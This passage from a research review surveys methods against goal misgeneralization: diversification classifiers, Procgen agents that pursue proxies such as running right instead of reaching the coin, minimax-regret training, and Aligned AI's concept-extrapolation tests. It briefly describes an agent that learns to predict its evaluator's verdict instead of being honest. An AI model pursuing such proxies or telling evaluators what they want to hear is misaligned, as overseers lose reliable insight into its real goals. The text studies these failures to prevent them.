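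Daniels and colleagues reran both methods in 2025 alongside ACE. This appears to be the only rerun of the pair from 2025 or 2026. It is not neutral, because ACE is their own method, which they describe as patent pending, and Aligned AI partly funded the work.

The tests used six datasets with complete correlations: points on a plane, two sets of joined images, the bird and celebrity photographs, and pairs of sentences in which negation words always go with a contradiction. They covered every method at five mix rates from 0.1 to 1, with three random seeds per configuration. They scored one head on the intended concept and the other on the spurious one, and compared their combined accuracy with that of standard training.

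DivDis again performed best at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, and both got worse as the mix rate moved away from those values. Daniels and colleagues have a stake in this result, but Benoit and colleagues, who found the same thing two years earlier, do not. It is probably the most reliable finding about these methods.

ACE was also sensitive to the mix rate. With a bound of 0.5, it beat the other methods at mix rates of 0.5 and above but did poorly below that. With a bound of 0.1, it did best of all the methods at a mix rate of 0.1 but lost accuracy as the mix rate rose. The decline is a little surprising, because a bound of 0.1 is valid at all five mix rates and the correct heads always get the lowest possible loss. A likely reason is that a low bound leaves much of the useful data unused. At a mix rate of 1, every target image could help to separate the two concepts, but ACE uses only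 about a tenth of them.

Pooling the disagreement groups helped ACE on imbalanced datasets but hurt it on balanced ones. Daniels and colleagues say this choice significantly affects accuracy.

### The bird photographs

In a separate test, Daniels and colleagues used Waterbirds, the original form of the bird photographs, in which the correlation between bird and background is incomplete. In the table, "worst group" is a method's lowest accuracy on any combination of bird and background.

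| Method | Bird, worst group (%) | Bird, average (%) | Background, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, bound of 0.5 | 70.9 ± 2.3 | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 90.7 ± 1.1 |
| DivDis | 67.7 ± 8.1 | 91.0 ± 3.2 | 72.9 ± 1.3 |
| ACE, bound of 0.1 | 53.9 ± 12.8 | 88.9 ± 1.3 | 74.0 ± 3.6 |
| Standard training | 51.1 ± 10.2 | 84.7 ± 2.9 | 63.1 ± 2.9 |
| D-BAT | 33.1 ± 23.4 | 60.2 ± 19.4 | 68.7 ± 1.5 |

ACE leads DivDis by 3.2 points on the worst group, but this is less than half of DivDis's spread, so a few more runs could easily reverse the order. ACE's lead on the background is much clearer. A developer who wants a bird classifier can't directly use a background classifier, but a clean one makes it easier to find the images most worth labeling. With a bound of 0.1, ACE was barely better than standard training.

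D-BAT's 33.1% is probably due more to the training settings than to the method. Daniels and colleagues trained on images for only five passes through the data, split between D-BAT's two networks. Benoit and colleagues, who call the number of passes an important setting for D-BAT, tried 30 and 100. They got 67.7% on the harder version of the dataset, where the correlation is complete. Daniels and colleagues' usual rule for when to stop training, which relies on held-out loss, also gave extremely poor results with D-BAT, so they switched to accuracy on source data.

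D-BAT also depends on its first network learning the background cleanly. When Daniels and colleagues gave that network background labels, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy rose to 50.3% and its average to 89.6%.

### Disagreement is not enough

The mix rate cannot explain every failure. A huge number of hypotheses can fit the source labels and disagree on target images, and most of them are useless. Benoit and colleagues prove that for $N$ target images with two possible labels, there can be $2N-1$ hypotheses where any two agree on at most half the images and each is at most 50% accurate.

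An example with four images shows how this can happen. Six hypotheses each label only two images correctly, a different pair for each hypothesis, and a seventh labels all four incorrectly. Any two of the seven agree on either two images or none, so the set is as diverse as DivDis could require, but even the best hypotheses are right only half the time, which is no better than chance.

The proof assumes a network flexible enough to produce any labeling. Real networks learn some labelings much more easily than others, and the methods depend on this difference to reach a sensible answer. Benoit and colleagues measured it with an *agreement score*. They trained two networks on the same labeling from different random starting weights, then counted how often the two agreed on new images. A high score means the labeling follows a pattern that this kind of network learns reliably.

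They applied this to everyday photographs from CIFAR-10, with a complete spurious correlation in the training data. The true labels scored 0.83, and labels that were random on the target images scored 0.63. The hypotheses from D-BAT and DivDis scored 0.82 and 0.81, so they were clearly not random, but they were only 60.1% and 57.3% accurate. The target data had a mix rate of 0.5, which suits DivDis, so the mix rate does not explain why it failed. DivDis had found a pattern that networks learn easily, but not the intended one.

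Daniels and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk for ACE, whose heads can disagree over irrelevant features. The other fundamental limitation they name is ACE's sensitivity to the assumed mix rate.

### Architecture and pretraining

The networks in the CIFAR-10 test started from random weights. Developers more often start from a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. This *pretraining* affects which patterns the network learns easily, and Benoit and colleagues found that it matters a great deal.

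The comparison covered ten combinations of architecture and pretraining on two datasets. One was the bird photographs with a complete correlation, and the other was Office-Home, which has 65 categories of everyday objects. The source data for Office-Home were product photographs and clip art, and the target data were ordinary photographs. The table shows five of the ten combinations, with worst-group accuracy for birds and average accuracy for objects. ResNet50 is a standard convolutional network, and ViT is a vision transformer, a newer design. MAE and Dino are methods of pretraining on unlabeled images.

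| Network | Birds: standard training (%) | Birds: D-BAT (%) | Birds: DivDis (%) | Objects: standard training (%) | Objects: D-BAT (%) | Objects: DivDis (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, no pretraining | 8.6 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 10.4 | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| ResNet50, labeled images | 30.1 | 67.7 | 70.5 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 55.9 |
| ViT, labeled images | 33.1 | 57.2 | 22.7 | 75.9 | 79.2 | 70.7 |
| ViT, MAE | 11.9 | 55.5 | 38.9 | 61.2 | 61.9 | 47.9 |
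| ViT, Dino | 9.2 | 47.6 | 11.2 | 55.5 | 61.6 | 10.3 |

Results were 10 to 20 points lower with the second-best network than with the best, and the best network for birds was not the best for objects. Accuracy on ImageNet itself did not predict how well a network would do. The MAE network had the highest ImageNet accuracy, and the Dino network, which had the third highest, failed completely with DivDis on both datasets.

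The original experiments with both methods used ResNet50 pretrained on labeled images, which was the best of the ten networks for birds, so the published results come from a favorable choice of network. Even with that network, DivDis reached 70.5% in Benoit and colleagues' test, compared with the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported. The setup may explain part of the difference, because Benoit and colleagues used another version of the photographs and turned off the random image alterations that DivDis normally applies during training.

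Diversification usually helped on the bird dataset, where D-BAT beat standard training with nine of the ten networks and DivDis did so with eight. On Office-Home, D-BAT beat standard training with eight of the ten, mostly by about three points or less, but DivDis did worse than standard training with seven, even when the oracle picked its better head. Office-Home has no deliberately added spurious correlation, so there may have been no obvious shortcut for the methods to avoid, and in that case forcing the heads to disagree can make them worse.

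### When the best network depends on the target data

Benoit and colleagues built an example in which a developer can't choose a good network before considering the target data. The true labels divided the ten CIFAR-10 categories into two groups of five. The researchers also used two artificial labelings of the same photographs, both of which matched the true labels on the training images. One was especially easy for a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network without convolutions, to learn. The other was especially easy for ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50.

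D-BAT's first classifier learns whichever artificial labeling its architecture is biased toward. Disagreeing with that labeling gives the right answer if the labeling is wrong for every target image (a mix rate of 1), but not if it is unrelated to the correct labels (a mix rate of 0.5).

Benoit and colleagues first chose target images on which the MLP's preferred labeling was always wrong and ResNet18's was unrelated to the truth. D-BAT's accuracy was 89.2% with the MLP and 56.7% with ResNet18. They then kept the same training images but chose target images on which ResNet18's preferred labeling was always wrong and the MLP's was unrelated to the truth. Accuracy was 55.4% with the MLP and 77.0% with ResNet18.

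Constructing this example required the true labels, so it does not show how often such reversals happen by accident. The effect was also milder when a vision transformer replaced the MLP, since the transformer still got 68.1% on the target data that favored ResNet18. The researchers ran the experiment only with D-BAT, though they expect DivDis to behave similarly.

### More than two hypotheses

Benoit and colleagues tested whether training more hypotheses helps when two miss the intended concept. They trained up to five with the second-best network in each case, but the extra hypotheses did not close the gap to the best network. On the bird dataset, D-BAT's best hypothesis stayed at 57.1% as hypotheses were added, because the third, fourth and fifth reached only about 45%. DivDis went from 49.4% with two heads to 51.7% with three and 48.4% with five, which is well within its spread. On Office-Home,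 D-BAT gained 0.7 points and DivDis lost 2.8.

Researchers testing DivDis found that it got worse as they increased the number of heads to 64. Their preliminary explanation is that its loss averages over all pairs of heads. With 64 heads there are 2,016 pairs, so one pair of identical heads barely affects the average. They suggest that penalizing the most similar pair might work better, but they did not test this.

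This result is limited evidence against using more heads, because the bird dataset was built around two concepts and a third head had no other obvious concept to learn. More heads might still help where several plausible features coincide, but the main advantage people expected from training many hypotheses has not appeared in tests so far.

### Larger datasets and ordinary ensembles

Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) tested D-BAT's loss and DivDis on ImageNet in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*. ("OOD" means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data.) They too were promoting their own method. They trained five classifiers at a time and averaged the predictions. On a set of especially difficult photographs, accuracy was 39.9% with ordinary training, 37.8% with D-BAT's loss and 36.3% with DivDis, compared with 37.9% for a single network.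 When an oracle picked the best of the five classifiers instead, accuracy on the same photographs was 36.6% with D-BAT's loss and 35.8% with DivDis, so better selection would not have helped.

The classifiers had hardly diversified. On mildly corrupted photographs, five ordinary classifiers gave an average of 1.09 different answers per image, where 1 means complete agreement. Classifiers trained with either diversification loss averaged 1.04. This tested whether the methods scale more than whether they solve the problem they were designed for, because ImageNet has no complete correlation to break. Rubinstein and colleagues also trained only the last two layers of each network and trained D-BAT's classifiers all at once, which its inventors had found less stable.

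Ordinary ensembles are sometimes a stronger baseline than the earlier bird results suggest. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) tested ordinary ensembles but did not rerun DivDis, D-BAT or ACE. The images were handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds. In training, each digit had its own set of backgrounds, so a network could get every label right by memorizing the backgrounds. Hidayat swapped the sets between digits in the test images.

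With four backgrounds per digit, a single network reached 37.5% accuracy and an ensemble of eight reached 42.1%. With eight backgrounds, the shortcut was harder to memorize, and the ensemble raised accuracy from 71.3% to 88.4%. With 32 or more, a single network was already above 91%. Averaging therefore helped most when the shortcut was moderately hard to learn. These figures are for networks trained with squared error. With cross-entropy, which DivDis, D-BAT and ACE use on source data, the largest gain was 5.3 points.

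### Moving to a new kind of data

The published settings can't be relied on to work in a new domain. The choice of network probably matters most. The methods may do poorly in a domain with no suitable pretrained network, such as video game frames, because they did poorly in tests without pretraining. Those results may be too pessimistic for simple graphics, though, because a small network with no pretraining did learn to separate digits from vehicles in the joined images.

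Trying many networks takes labels as well as computing time, because one cannot tell from source accuracy which network has found the intended concept. The guarantee from Lee and colleagues for choosing among hypotheses gives a rough estimate of how many labels are needed. Ten networks with two heads each make 20 candidates. If the best is 15 points more accurate than the next, which was roughly the best network's lead on Office-Home, about 600 randomly chosen labels are enough to find it with 95% probability. The guarantee overestimates the number needed, but the real number could still be far above the 16 or so labels used in the original experiments.

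Labels on a few randomly chosen target examples can also be used to estimate the mix rate. If a model from standard training has learned the spurious feature, its error rate on the target data is roughly the mix rate. With 50 labels and a true mix rate of 0.2, the estimate would usually be within 0.11 of the true value. That is accurate enough to tell whether D-BAT is a poor choice or a bound of 0.5 is too high. Benoit and colleagues suggest using such an estimate to combine the DivDis and D-BAT losses, or collecting target data with a mix rate that suits the chosen method.

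If no suitable target data exist, a developer may be able to generate them. Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Biases with Diverse Ensembles and Diffusion Models*, trained image generators on data with complete correlations between features such as color and shape. Partway through training, the generators produced images with new combinations of those features, which worked about as well as real images for making classifiers disagree. Images from earlier in training were poor, and new combinations became rare if training went on too long. The tests used simple shapes and small sets of faces, and a developer who doesn't know which features coincide would find it hard to tell when to stop training the generator.

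## Games in which the intended goal and a proxy coincide

To test this approach on reward functions, researchers need games in which an agent can earn full reward during training while pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues built four by modifying Procgen, a set of simple arcade games that includes CoinRun. In each game, they trained an agent with the correct reward on levels that followed one pattern, then tested it on levels with a different pattern.

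### Four test beds

The agents' only input was the pixels on the screen. Each agent normally trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

| Game | Intended reward | Training levels | Proxy | Test levels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reach the coin | Coin always at the right-hand end | Move right | Coin in a random reachable place | Agent ran to the end and generally ignored the coin |
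| Maze I | Reach the cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Go to the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Agent went to the corner |
| Maze II | Reach a yellow diagonal line | Line in a random place | Go to the yellow object | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line | Agent chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Collect keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Agent collected surplus keys before opening the last chest |

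In CoinRun and Maze I, an object coincides with a position. In Maze II, a color coincides with a shape, and position doesn't identify the goal because the line is somewhere new in every maze. The agent chose the yellow gem over the red line in 89% of 102 test runs, which exclude those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. Whether this is a failure depends on what the designer wanted. Nothing in training favors "line" over "yellow", so choosing the red line would also have been a guess.

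In Keys and Chests, touching a key picks it up, and touching a chest while carrying a key uses up the key and opens the chest. Only opening a chest earns reward. When keys are scarce, almost every key leads to a reward, so an agent does well by collecting keys. When keys are plentiful, half of them are useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

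The training rewards in this game leave little ambiguity about the goal, because picking up a key is never rewarded. A reward model fitted to them should learn to reward opening chests, so several such models should differ little. The agent still acquired a habit that worked only while keys were scarce. Training several reward functions therefore suits the failures in CoinRun and the mazes better than this one.

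### How much variety prevents the failure

Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. Randomizing its position in just 2% of levels (about 2,000 out of 100,000) greatly reduced how often agents missed the coin and ran to the end, and randomizing it in more levels reduced this further.

The estimated rate at which an agent would run into an invisible coin serves as a baseline for coins hit by accident. Even the agent that had never seen a coin away from the wall missed the coin somewhat less often than this baseline implies, so it may have been slightly attracted to the coin.

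Shah and colleagues at DeepMind reran the CoinRun experiment with a different learning algorithm, a network with memory, and ten random seeds. They trained on almost 100 million levels, about a thousand times as many as Langosco and colleagues, and the agent still ran to the end of the level. This is good evidence that more levels of the same kind do not help. Their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so they found no sign of the slight attraction to the coin.

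They then varied how far from the end the coin could appear. Agents trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. The coin's position varied in steps of 10% of the level's length. If the three possible positions were equally likely, even this narrow range put the coin away from the end in two thirds of the training levels.

For Maze I, Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents with the cheese placed randomly within a square region in the top right corner, and made the region larger for each successive agent. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), which examines one of these agents, describes 15 of them, with regions from 1×1 to 15×15 on a 25×25 grid. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

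This surprised Langosco and colleagues, because going straight to the corner no longer reliably finds the cheese. One explanation is that ruling out the simplest proxy leaves others. With a 5×5 region, an agent can do well by going to the corner and then looking for cheese nearby, which fails when the cheese is on the other side of the maze. But a similar strategy would have worked in CoinRun with coins in the rightmost 20%, and those agents learned the intended goal. It is hard to predict how much variety is enough.

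### The actor and the critic learned different proxies

Langosco and colleagues' agents each use one network with two heads. The *actor* chooses actions, and the *critic* estimates how much discounted reward the agent will collect from its current situation. During training, the critic's estimates help determine whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, and the actor becomes more or less likely to repeat it accordingly. After training, the actor can play without the critic.

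One test of what the critic had learned in CoinRun compared its estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level and the coin made no discernible difference, so the critic seemed to value reaching the wall.

In a further test, the agent could walk through the wall. An agent whose goal was to reach the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. The critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall, so the actor was moving away from the position the critic rated highest. Reaching the coin, reaching the wall and moving right had all coincided in training. The actor had learned to move right, the critic had learned to value the wall, and neither had learned the intended goal of reaching the coin.

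Inspecting only one head can mislead a developer about an agent's goal. A developer who looked only at the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall, and would have been wrong in all 114 cases. The opposite mistake is more dangerous because, as Langosco and colleagues point out, an actor could pursue a proxy even if the critic had learned the correct values. Inspecting the critic would then be falsely reassuring.

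A critic is also an imperfect guide to reward because it predicts future reward. It can rate a place highly because reward usually follows there, even if the place itself earns nothing. Reward models avoid this problem because they predict the reward for the current step. But choosing the right reward model only determines what the agent trains on, so the developer still has to test the agent's behavior in new levels to find out what the actor learned.

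### A preference that depends on the random seed

The preference for color in Maze II is probably more of an accident than a fact about how neural networks process images. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents to investigate the preference.

They first found a flaw in the original maze. The game shrinks each image from 512 pixels across to 64 before the agent sees it, which made the line invisible about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. They then built a simpler version with small mazes, pure colors and no dead ends. The first agent they trained on it still chose the yellow gem over the red line. A training run now took 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could repeat it many times.

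Researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. They tested each agent on the same 1,000 mazes. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, most agents strongly preferred the gem. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Most of the agents remained competent, so changing the seed had changed which goal they pursued without affecting their skill.

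Their explanation is based on how the agent receives the image. A screen image consists of three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find the yellow line using either the red grid or the green one, and nothing in training favors one over the other. In the green grid, a green line looks just like the yellow line from training, whereas the gem has the wrong shape, so an agent that relies on this grid should choose the line. In the red grid, the yellow gem is bright and the green line is not, so an agent that relies on that grid should choose the gem.

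To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents with a preference split roughly evenly between the two. Those that preferred green to red also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as the explanation predicts, but this relationship accounted for only 56% of the variation, so some agents must have learned something else. In a further set of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one was highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, so a developer who trained a handful of agents would probably never see such a case.

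These results complicate the argument against ordinary ensembles. When one proxy is much easier to learn than the intended goal, as in CoinRun, agents trained with different seeds learn the same proxy. When two features are about equally easy to learn, new seeds alone can produce agents that disagree. However, the candidates may not match human concepts. Two of these agents that chose differently between a green line and a yellow gem differed mostly in which grid they used, though someone watching them would naturally conclude that one cared about shape and the other about color.

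*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* found the opposite preference in another maze game, where shape generally mattered more than color. The study trained 108 agents to reach objects with particular colors and shapes, then gave them pairs of objects they had not seen together. Each agent used a single random seed, which is a weakness given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found, although the large number of goal combinations partly makes up for it.

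In about 90% of object pairs not used for fitting, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often. Many agents had trained on one goal and then another, and they still valued features of the first goal after the second stage. The mazes in the second stage contained only the new goal, so nothing in that stage trained the agents to stop valuing the old one. If the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, the agents learned to value the new feature much less than they otherwise would have. Further training may therefore fail to correct a proxy that still earns reward.

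### Training on levels that expose the proxy

The main alternative to training several reward functions is to make sure the agent trains on levels where the proxy fails, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues call *distinguishing* levels. A few may already be present, but they can have little effect on ordinary training if they are rare.

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. An agent that always pursues the proxy plays perfectly in the other 99% and can lose at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average return is within 0.01 of the best possible. Training that stops once an agent is that close to the best average can therefore produce this agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the general version of this result. The same agent could lose most of its return after deployment if nearly all the new levels are distinguishing.

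Their remedy is to train for the worst case, measured by *regret*. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ is

$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

where $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected discounted reward that the policy earns in that level under the intended reward $R$. The first term is the best that any policy could do there. If the best route to some cheese is worth 0.9 and the agent runs to an empty corner and gets nothing, its regret is 0.9. If the cheese is in the corner and the agent takes the best route to it, the regret is zero.

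*Minimax-regret training* looks for the policy whose regret is lowest when an adversary chooses the levels:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\Lambda}\;G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$$

Here $\Lambda$ is a probability distribution over levels, and $G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$ is the average regret under it. As long as the agent pursues the proxy, the adversary can raise the agent's regret by choosing distinguishing levels more often. An adversary that looked for low returns instead could keep choosing levels where the cheese is unreachable, which have zero regret because no policy can do better in them.

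A policy that can see the whole level could play every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within $\varepsilon$ of that, the policy's regret is at most $\varepsilon$ on the worst mix of levels, and therefore on any mix it meets after deployment, provided the adversary could have chosen those levels. If the agent cannot see everything that matters, the bound must also include the regret that no policy can avoid.

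In practice the adversary is a procedure for choosing which levels to practice on. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two existing procedures, prioritized level replay and ACCEL. (ACCEL is short for adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels.) Both keep a collection of levels and repeat these steps:

1. Generate some new levels, let the current agent play them, and estimate its regret in each.
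2. Add the levels with the highest regret to the collection and drop those with the lowest.
3. At other times, pick levels from the collection, train the agent on them with the correct reward, and update the regret estimates.

ACCEL adds a fourth step, in which it makes small random changes to the levels it has just used for training, estimates the agent's regret in the altered versions, and makes them candidates for the collection too. One useful level can therefore produce many similar ones.

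### Results in three maze games

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three games for their tests. *Cheese in the Corner* resembles Maze I, with the cheese in the top left corner in non-distinguishing levels. In *Cheese on a Dish*, the cheese and a dish share a square in non-distinguishing levels but are apart in distinguishing ones. In their version of *Keys and Chests*, most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in the training distribution from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%.

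With ordinary training, agents pursued the proxy in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests until about 10% of levels distinguished the intended goal from the proxy. In Cheese on a Dish, 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun may therefore not be enough in other games.

Both procedures generally did better. In Cheese in the Corner, all versions produced agents that sought the cheese when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some versions needed fewer. The strongest version, ACCEL with exact knowledge of the best possible return in each level, performed well in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, down to one in 100,000. These results are averages over only three to eight random seeds per game, but the differences between the best method and ordinary training were large.

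When no training level was distinguishing, the outcome depended on ACCEL's edits. In the main experiments, the edits could not make a level distinguishing, and the agents failed. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could, ACCEL prevented the failure. The adversary therefore needs some way to reach levels that expose the proxy.

The method also needs the correct reward in those levels. This is easy to provide in these games because the program can detect when the mouse reaches the cheese, but it is much harder when the reward comes from human judgments or from a model trained on familiar situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in these unusual cases.

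Minimax-regret training needs correct rewards throughout, and the agents in these experiments trained for 200 to 400 million steps. With several reward functions, the developer needs only enough labels to choose among the candidates. Minimax-regret training cannot start unless the correct reward is available in new levels, but when it is available, training on it makes more sense than reconstructing it from candidates.

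Human feedback that is accurate throughout training may also fail to prevent goal misgeneralization. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers an agent that should answer questions honestly and receives feedback from an evaluator who can make mistakes. Even if the evaluator makes none during training, the agent may learn to predict the evaluator's verdict instead of learning to be honest. The verdict is a proxy for the truth, and adding more situations in which the two agree does not help the agent distinguish them.

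### The difficulty of measuring regret

The strongest version of ACCEL computed the best possible return in each maze with an algorithm that solves the maze exactly. Such an algorithm is rarely available, so the more realistic versions estimated the best possible return from the highest return the agent had achieved in the level.

That estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose a level contains three chests, but the agent usually opens one and has never opened more. The level's estimated regret is about zero, so the adversary has no basis for keeping it, even though the agent could have opened two more chests. In Keys and Chests, where distinguishing levels contain few chests and agents seldom do well in them by chance, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. It also did worse than plain level replay, probably because its more flexible adversary had more ways to act on the bad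 estimates.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, in *No Regrets*, had already found that common approximations of regret do not correlate with true regret. They proposed choosing levels by *learnability* instead. A level in which the agent succeeds with probability $p$ has learnability $p(1-p)$, which is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts this measure because exact regret is intractable in complex environments.

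Learnability may be a poor choice for preventing goal misgeneralization. If an agent always runs past the cheese in some level, its success rate there is $p=0$, so learnability gives the level the lowest possible score, while true regret would rank it near the top. Learnability would select distinguishing levels only where the agent sometimes reaches the cheese by accident. Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had studied learnability in connection with goal misgeneralization.

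Generating the levels is a separate problem. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) shows that replay methods fail in larger environments because they rely on randomly generated levels. It proposes a new regret measure and a learned generator that doesn't have to lay out the whole level in advance. Learning could stagnate even if the adversary estimated regret perfectly. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that once the agent's regret is as low as it can go in the worst levels, the adversary keeps choosing those levels, although the agent could still improve in others.

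### When the agent outgrows the proxy

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, followed agents through ordinary training, without an adversary, on a simpler version of Cheese in the Corner with an 11×11 grid and no inner walls. In the main experiment, the cheese was in a random place in 60% of levels and in the top left corner in the rest.

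The agents learned to seek the cheese in stages. They first moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. In a typical run, the agent then began taking a shortest path to the corner, choosing one that passed through the cheese if there was one. Only later did it start going straight to the cheese. Each strategy lasted for a long time and then gave way quite suddenly to the next. If training had stopped during the second stage, the agent would have been competent but had the wrong goal, even though most of its training levels were informative.

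They explain this as a tradeoff between regret and complexity. In their idealized model, learning favors the strategy with the lowest value of

$$nG+\lambda\log n$$

where $n$ is the number of playthroughs so far, $G$ is the strategy's average regret, and $\lambda$ measures its complexity. Their estimates of $\lambda$ for the three strategies averaged 28, 126 and 329. A simple strategy with some regret can win at first, but the regret term grows faster than the complexity term. The switch from a simpler strategy to a more complex one comes when

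$$\frac{n}{\log n}=\frac{\lambda_{\text{complex}}-\lambda_{\text{simple}}}{G_{\text{simple}}-G_{\text{complex}}}$$

Going to the corner has regret only in levels where the cheese is elsewhere. If those levels become half as common, the regret gap halves and the switch takes roughly twice as many playthroughs. If they disappear, the gap is zero and the switch never happens, which agrees with the compression formula of Marty and colleagues for image labels. The formula may also explain why an adversary helps, since making such levels more common widens the regret gap and makes the switch happen sooner.

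The model describes an idealized form of Bayesian learning, and Elliott and colleagues say its exact relationship to gradient descent is still unknown. The sequence of strategies also varied with the settings. The agents skipped the second strategy when they discounted later rewards less heavily and at least 60% of levels had randomly placed cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that when the reward in distinguishing levels is unreliable, future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in those levels and still encourage the agent to behave safely. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes that future work take a step toward this by minimizing worst-case regret over different assumptions about how closely a proxy reward correlates with the true one. It identifies estimating how often the agent visits each situation as the main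 obstacle.

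## The CoinRun experiment with two learned reward functions

Levels that expose the proxy help an agent only if someone can supply the correct reward in them. In 2021 Stuart Armstrong, a co-founder of Aligned AI, posted a research proposal for cases where nobody can supply that reward. He wanted a program that would take ordinary CoinRun levels, where the coin is always at the right-hand wall, and produce both "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand side" as possible rewards.

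### The problem as Armstrong posed it

CoinRun was a small version of the problem in his motivating example, an agent trained on videos of happy people. The agent might learn to make more such videos for itself to watch, when its designer wanted it to make real people happy. It cannot pursue the designer's goal unless that goal is among the reward functions it considers, so the first step is to generate that reward function.

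Armstrong wanted the candidate rewards to be independent of each other, not just different. Nobody had yet defined this independence in general, although the two independent rewards in CoinRun are obvious. Ideally, every reasonable reward function would be some function of the few that the program generated. He illustrated the approach with photographs of huskies and lions. He hoped a program would use them to produce one classifier based on color, another on landscape and a third on the animal.

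Armstrong also asked readers whether anyone had already done this, offering $50 for the first relevant reference and $100 for the best. He ruled out Bayesian programs that start with a list of reward functions and narrow it down to the coin and the wall as evidence comes in, which he considered trivial. He also ruled out programs that are given a list of features, including the coin and the right-hand side, and calculate how much each one matters. In both cases a person has already thought of the coin and the wall, which is the hard part. He wanted a neural network to find both rewards from the game data alone. He would have accepted two policies instead of two rewards, since anyone could test them by putting the coin in the middle of a level and watching what each policy did.

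Two readers pointed to earlier work on training an ensemble of reward models on human preferences and asking people for more feedback where the models disagree. One of them doubted that the ensemble would be diverse enough, because a coin model and a wall model predict the same reward throughout training. That reader suggested measuring differences between the networks' internal representations instead of their predictions.

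### Tanks and smiling faces

Aligned AI first tried the idea on images. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated a well-known and probably untrue story about a military tank detector that had learned to recognize the weather. They collected pictures of tanks on bright days and of forests without tanks on dark days, then trained a classifier on them, starting from a pretrained vision transformer. The classifier separated the training images perfectly. On unlabeled images with a weaker link between tanks and brightness, most of the pictures in the half it scored as more tank-like had no tank.

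Their algorithm then used the unlabeled images to find a second hypothesis. To show how it differed from the first, they looked for the images on which the two disagreed most. One pair of images was enough to show the difference. The first hypothesis classified one image as a tank and the other as a forest, and the second hypothesis did the reverse. The second hypothesis classified the unlabeled images correctly. A reader who asked how the algorithm worked was told that a forthcoming paper would give the details.

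The company also released a test set, which *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes. Every labeled image shows either a smiling face with the word "HAPPY" across it or an unsmiling face with the word "SAD". The unlabeled images include the other two combinations. An algorithm must produce one classifier for the expression and another for the word. A person can then label one ambiguous image to show which classifier was intended.

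Aligned AI's best score was 0.925, at a mix rate of 10%. A score of 0.75 takes almost no skill, because half of the test images are of the two familiar kinds and an algorithm can guess on the rest. If the classifiers were perfect on the familiar half, 0.925 means they got 85% of the conflicting images right. This is a good result at such a low mix rate, though the company designed the data itself and had not published its method.

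One reader objected that the task was just clustering. A program could sort the unlabeled images into four groups, use the labels to identify the two familiar groups, and construct both classifiers by assigning the other two groups to the classes in the two possible ways. Aligned AI replied that it intended the test as a toy model of a deployed system in which features that occurred together in training begin to occur separately.

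The clustering view is a convenient way to see what the algorithm had to achieve in CoinRun. Frames from the game also fall into four groups:

| What happens in the frame | Reward seen in training | Coin reward | Wall reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reaches the coin at the wall | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent reaches the coin elsewhere | Never seen | 1 | 0 |
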